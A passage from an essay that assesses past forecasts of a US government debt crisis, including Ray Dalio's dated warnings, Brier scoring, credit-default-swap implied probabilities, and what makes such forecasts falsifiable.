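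The dated forecasts do badly on these checks. The laws that Figgie's coauthor later credited with preventing the crisis were too small to have done so, and one of them was already in force when *Bankruptcy 1995* came out. Congress did tighten the budget before Bowles's deadline, but yields had been falling while it was still deadlocked.

If attentive legislators had been preventing crises, one should have occurred after they stopped paying attention. Auerbach and Yagan date that change to about 2004, and there has still been no crisis. Even if we exclude every year before 2005 because Congress might have been averting a crisis, the remaining 22 years lower the probability of a 10 percent annual hazard rate from 50 percent to about 11 percent.

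A stronger version of the excuse is that investors may have stayed calm because they expected Congress to respond eventually, as it had before. In that case, their calm was evidence that they trusted Congress, not that the debt was harmless, and that trust could run out. Auerbach and Yagan point out that any fiscal path is sustainable if future policy responds strongly enough to high deficits. A forecaster therefore has to predict how Congress will behave and how long lenders will wait for it to respond.

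Repeated warnings may make Congress less likely to respond. In his reply for the Levy Economics Institute, James Galbraith cites Kogan and Bernstein's admission that a quarter century of alarming debt graphs had not led the political system to act. He sees this as a sign that Congress can learn from false alarms. His point is partly fair, but ignoring a warning because earlier ones failed makes sense only if the circumstances are similar, and the interest bill is higher than it was in 2011.

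Some warnings were meant to win a political argument, not to forecast. Driskill recalls a 1982 meeting at the San Francisco Fed where Milton Friedman told economists that the rising deficits were not a problem, but wanted ideas for stoking fear of them so that people would support a smaller government. This is one man's memory, and most forecasters surely believe what they say. But a warning made for political effect is poor evidence about the debt, whether or not a crisis follows.

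### Ray Dalio's record

Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, is probably the best-known person now predicting a date for an American debt crisis. In 2025 he said, "My guess would be three years, give or take a year, something like that." In another version of the forecast, he gave the margin as "a year or two." The investment adviser Lance Roberts responded by listing Dalio's earlier warnings in *Ray Dalio Is Predicting A Financial Crisis…Again*, published by Advisor Perspectives. The table compares those warnings with what followed.

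| Date | Warning | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1981–82 | A depression, after a wave of debt defaults | Mexico defaulted in August 1982; the US recession ended that November |
| March 2015 | The Federal Reserve could repeat its mistake of 1937 | It began raising rates that December; no recession until 2020 |
| January 2016 | A 75-year debt supercycle is ending | US government debt kept growing |
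| September 2018 | A downturn in about two years | A recession in 2020, because of the pandemic |
| January 2019 | A significant risk of recession | The same recession |
| October 2022 | A "perfect storm" for the economy | Stocks reached their low that month; no recession |
| September 2023 | The US is going to have a debt crisis | None by December 2026 |
| 2025 | A debt crisis in about three years | Undecided until 2029 or 2030 |

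Most of the entries in Roberts's list of Dalio's forecasts are about recessions or markets, though Roberts presents the list as a poor record of predicting debt crises. Only the last two clearly predict a crisis in US government debt. The 2023 forecast has no date in the list, and the 2025 one still has years to run. Roberts also works mainly from headlines, which tend to sound more certain than the interviews behind them. The list does show that Dalio often expects trouble sooner than it comes. He admits the largest error, which was being so sure of a depression in 1981 and 1982 that he told Congress about it.

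The theory behind Dalio's three-year forecast allows a much wider range of dates. *How Countries Go Broke* (Dalio, 2025) says that large debt cycles last about 80 years, "give or take 25 years", and that the current one began at the end of the Second World War. It could therefore end anywhere between 2000 and 2050. The three-year figure must come from his reading of current conditions, since a crisis in 2045 would fit the theory as well as one in 2029.

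Dalio's historical evidence also sounds more alarming than it is. He writes that only about 20 percent of the roughly 750 currencies that have existed since 1700 remain. If all of them had existed from the start, losing 80 percent over 325 years would take an annual loss rate of only 0.5 percent. Most currencies began later, so the true rate is higher; if currencies were at risk for a century on average, it would be about 1.6 percent. Some also disappeared without a crisis, as the German mark did when Germany adopted the euro. On the other side, Driskill cites Britain, whose government debt averaged 117 percent of GDP from 1700 to 2004 and twice reached about 270 percent without a default. But Britain is a notable survivor, so its record is no more typical than that of the currencies that vanished.

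Dalio concedes that "there have been many warnings about pending debt crises that never happened." He thinks this has made people complacent. Those missed warnings should also make people ask how confident he is in his own, since he has not given a probability.

### Forecasts that can fail

A forecast that others can score needs an event, a date, a probability and any conditions. The event has to be one that both sides would recognize. "A debt crisis" is too vague, since some people would say that the inflation of 2022 or the yields of October 2026 already qualify. A better event would be the 10-year Treasury yield rising by at least 3 percentage points within three months and staying at that level for six more. That would exclude the British panic of 2022, which ended too soon, and the rise in American yields in 2026, which was too small and too slow.

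The conditions attached to a forecast matter because Congress may act before the deadline. A forecaster can say in advance, for example, that the prediction lapses if new laws cut the primary deficit by more than 1 percent of GDP, but can't decide after the deadline that some law was important enough to cancel it.

A few existing forecasts come close to this standard. Evans, Kotlikoff and Phillips (2012), in *Game Over*, simulated how long the government could continue its current policy. They found a 35 percent chance that it would become unsustainable within roughly 30 years, and an average time of about a century before it did. If the risk were constant, the 2012 policy would have had an 82 percent chance of lasting until 2026, so the lack of a crisis so far is little evidence against the forecast. When the average interest rate on the debt was 1.4 percent, the Manhattan Institute forecast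 that rates of 5 percent, with modest new spending or tax cuts, could push debt toward 300 percent of GDP within three decades. New 10-year bonds now pay 5 percent, but the average rate on the debt is still about 3.5 percent. The brokerage billionaire Thomas Peterffy, whom Driskill quotes, said in 2024 that default was inevitable, "Whether it's five years from now, or 20 years from now", which is vague but sets a deadline of 2044.

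Statisticians often score such forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose three people forecast the chance of a crisis in each of the 17 two-year periods since 1992. One always says 90 percent, one says 2 percent and one says zero. Their average scores are 0.81, 0.0004 and 0. If there had been a crisis in one of the periods, the scores would be 0.76, 0.057 and 0.059. The first forecaster still does far worse than the others, despite being right once. But the other two score almost the same, even though the difference between thinking a crisis is possible and ruling it out is what matters for an event this damaging.

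Forecasts of rare events also take too long to score. A forecaster could build a record much faster by predicting the steps that are supposed to lead to a crisis, such as next year's interest bill, the yield on 10-year notes or the share of debt that foreigners own. If a forecaster keeps getting those wrong, readers have no special reason to listen to their prediction of the crisis itself.

The price of a credit default swap can be used to estimate the probability of one kind of crisis, a default. The swap is an insurance contract that pays if a borrower misses a payment. Dividing the yearly premium by the share of the bond's value that the insurance would pay gives a rough probability of default. For example, a premium of 0.4 percent with an expected payout of 40 percent implies a risk of 1 percent a year. Driskill called the cost of insuring US debt "quite modest" in late 2024.

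Even that rough probability is hard to interpret. The payout depends on the market price of the cheapest eligible bond, and the 1.25 percent, 30-year bonds that the Treasury sold in May 2020 are worth less than half their face value at current yields. With a payout of 55 percent, the same premium implies a risk of only about 0.7 percent. Buyers are also often insuring against a payment missed because of the debt ceiling. In the spring of 2023, one-year insurance cost more than five-year insurance, as would be expected if buyers were worried about a vote in Congress that summer. The contracts pay nothing if the government repays every dollar on time, even if inflation has made those dollars worth much less.

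Forecasting platforms, where people post probabilities or bet on events, can cover inflation and yields as well as default. They work best on questions that resolve within months, because participants then learn from their mistakes. Participants have little reason to be careful with a question about 2045. On platforms that use real money, anyone betting on a crisis that far off would also have to tie up the stake for decades, and might be paid in dollars that the crisis had devalued.
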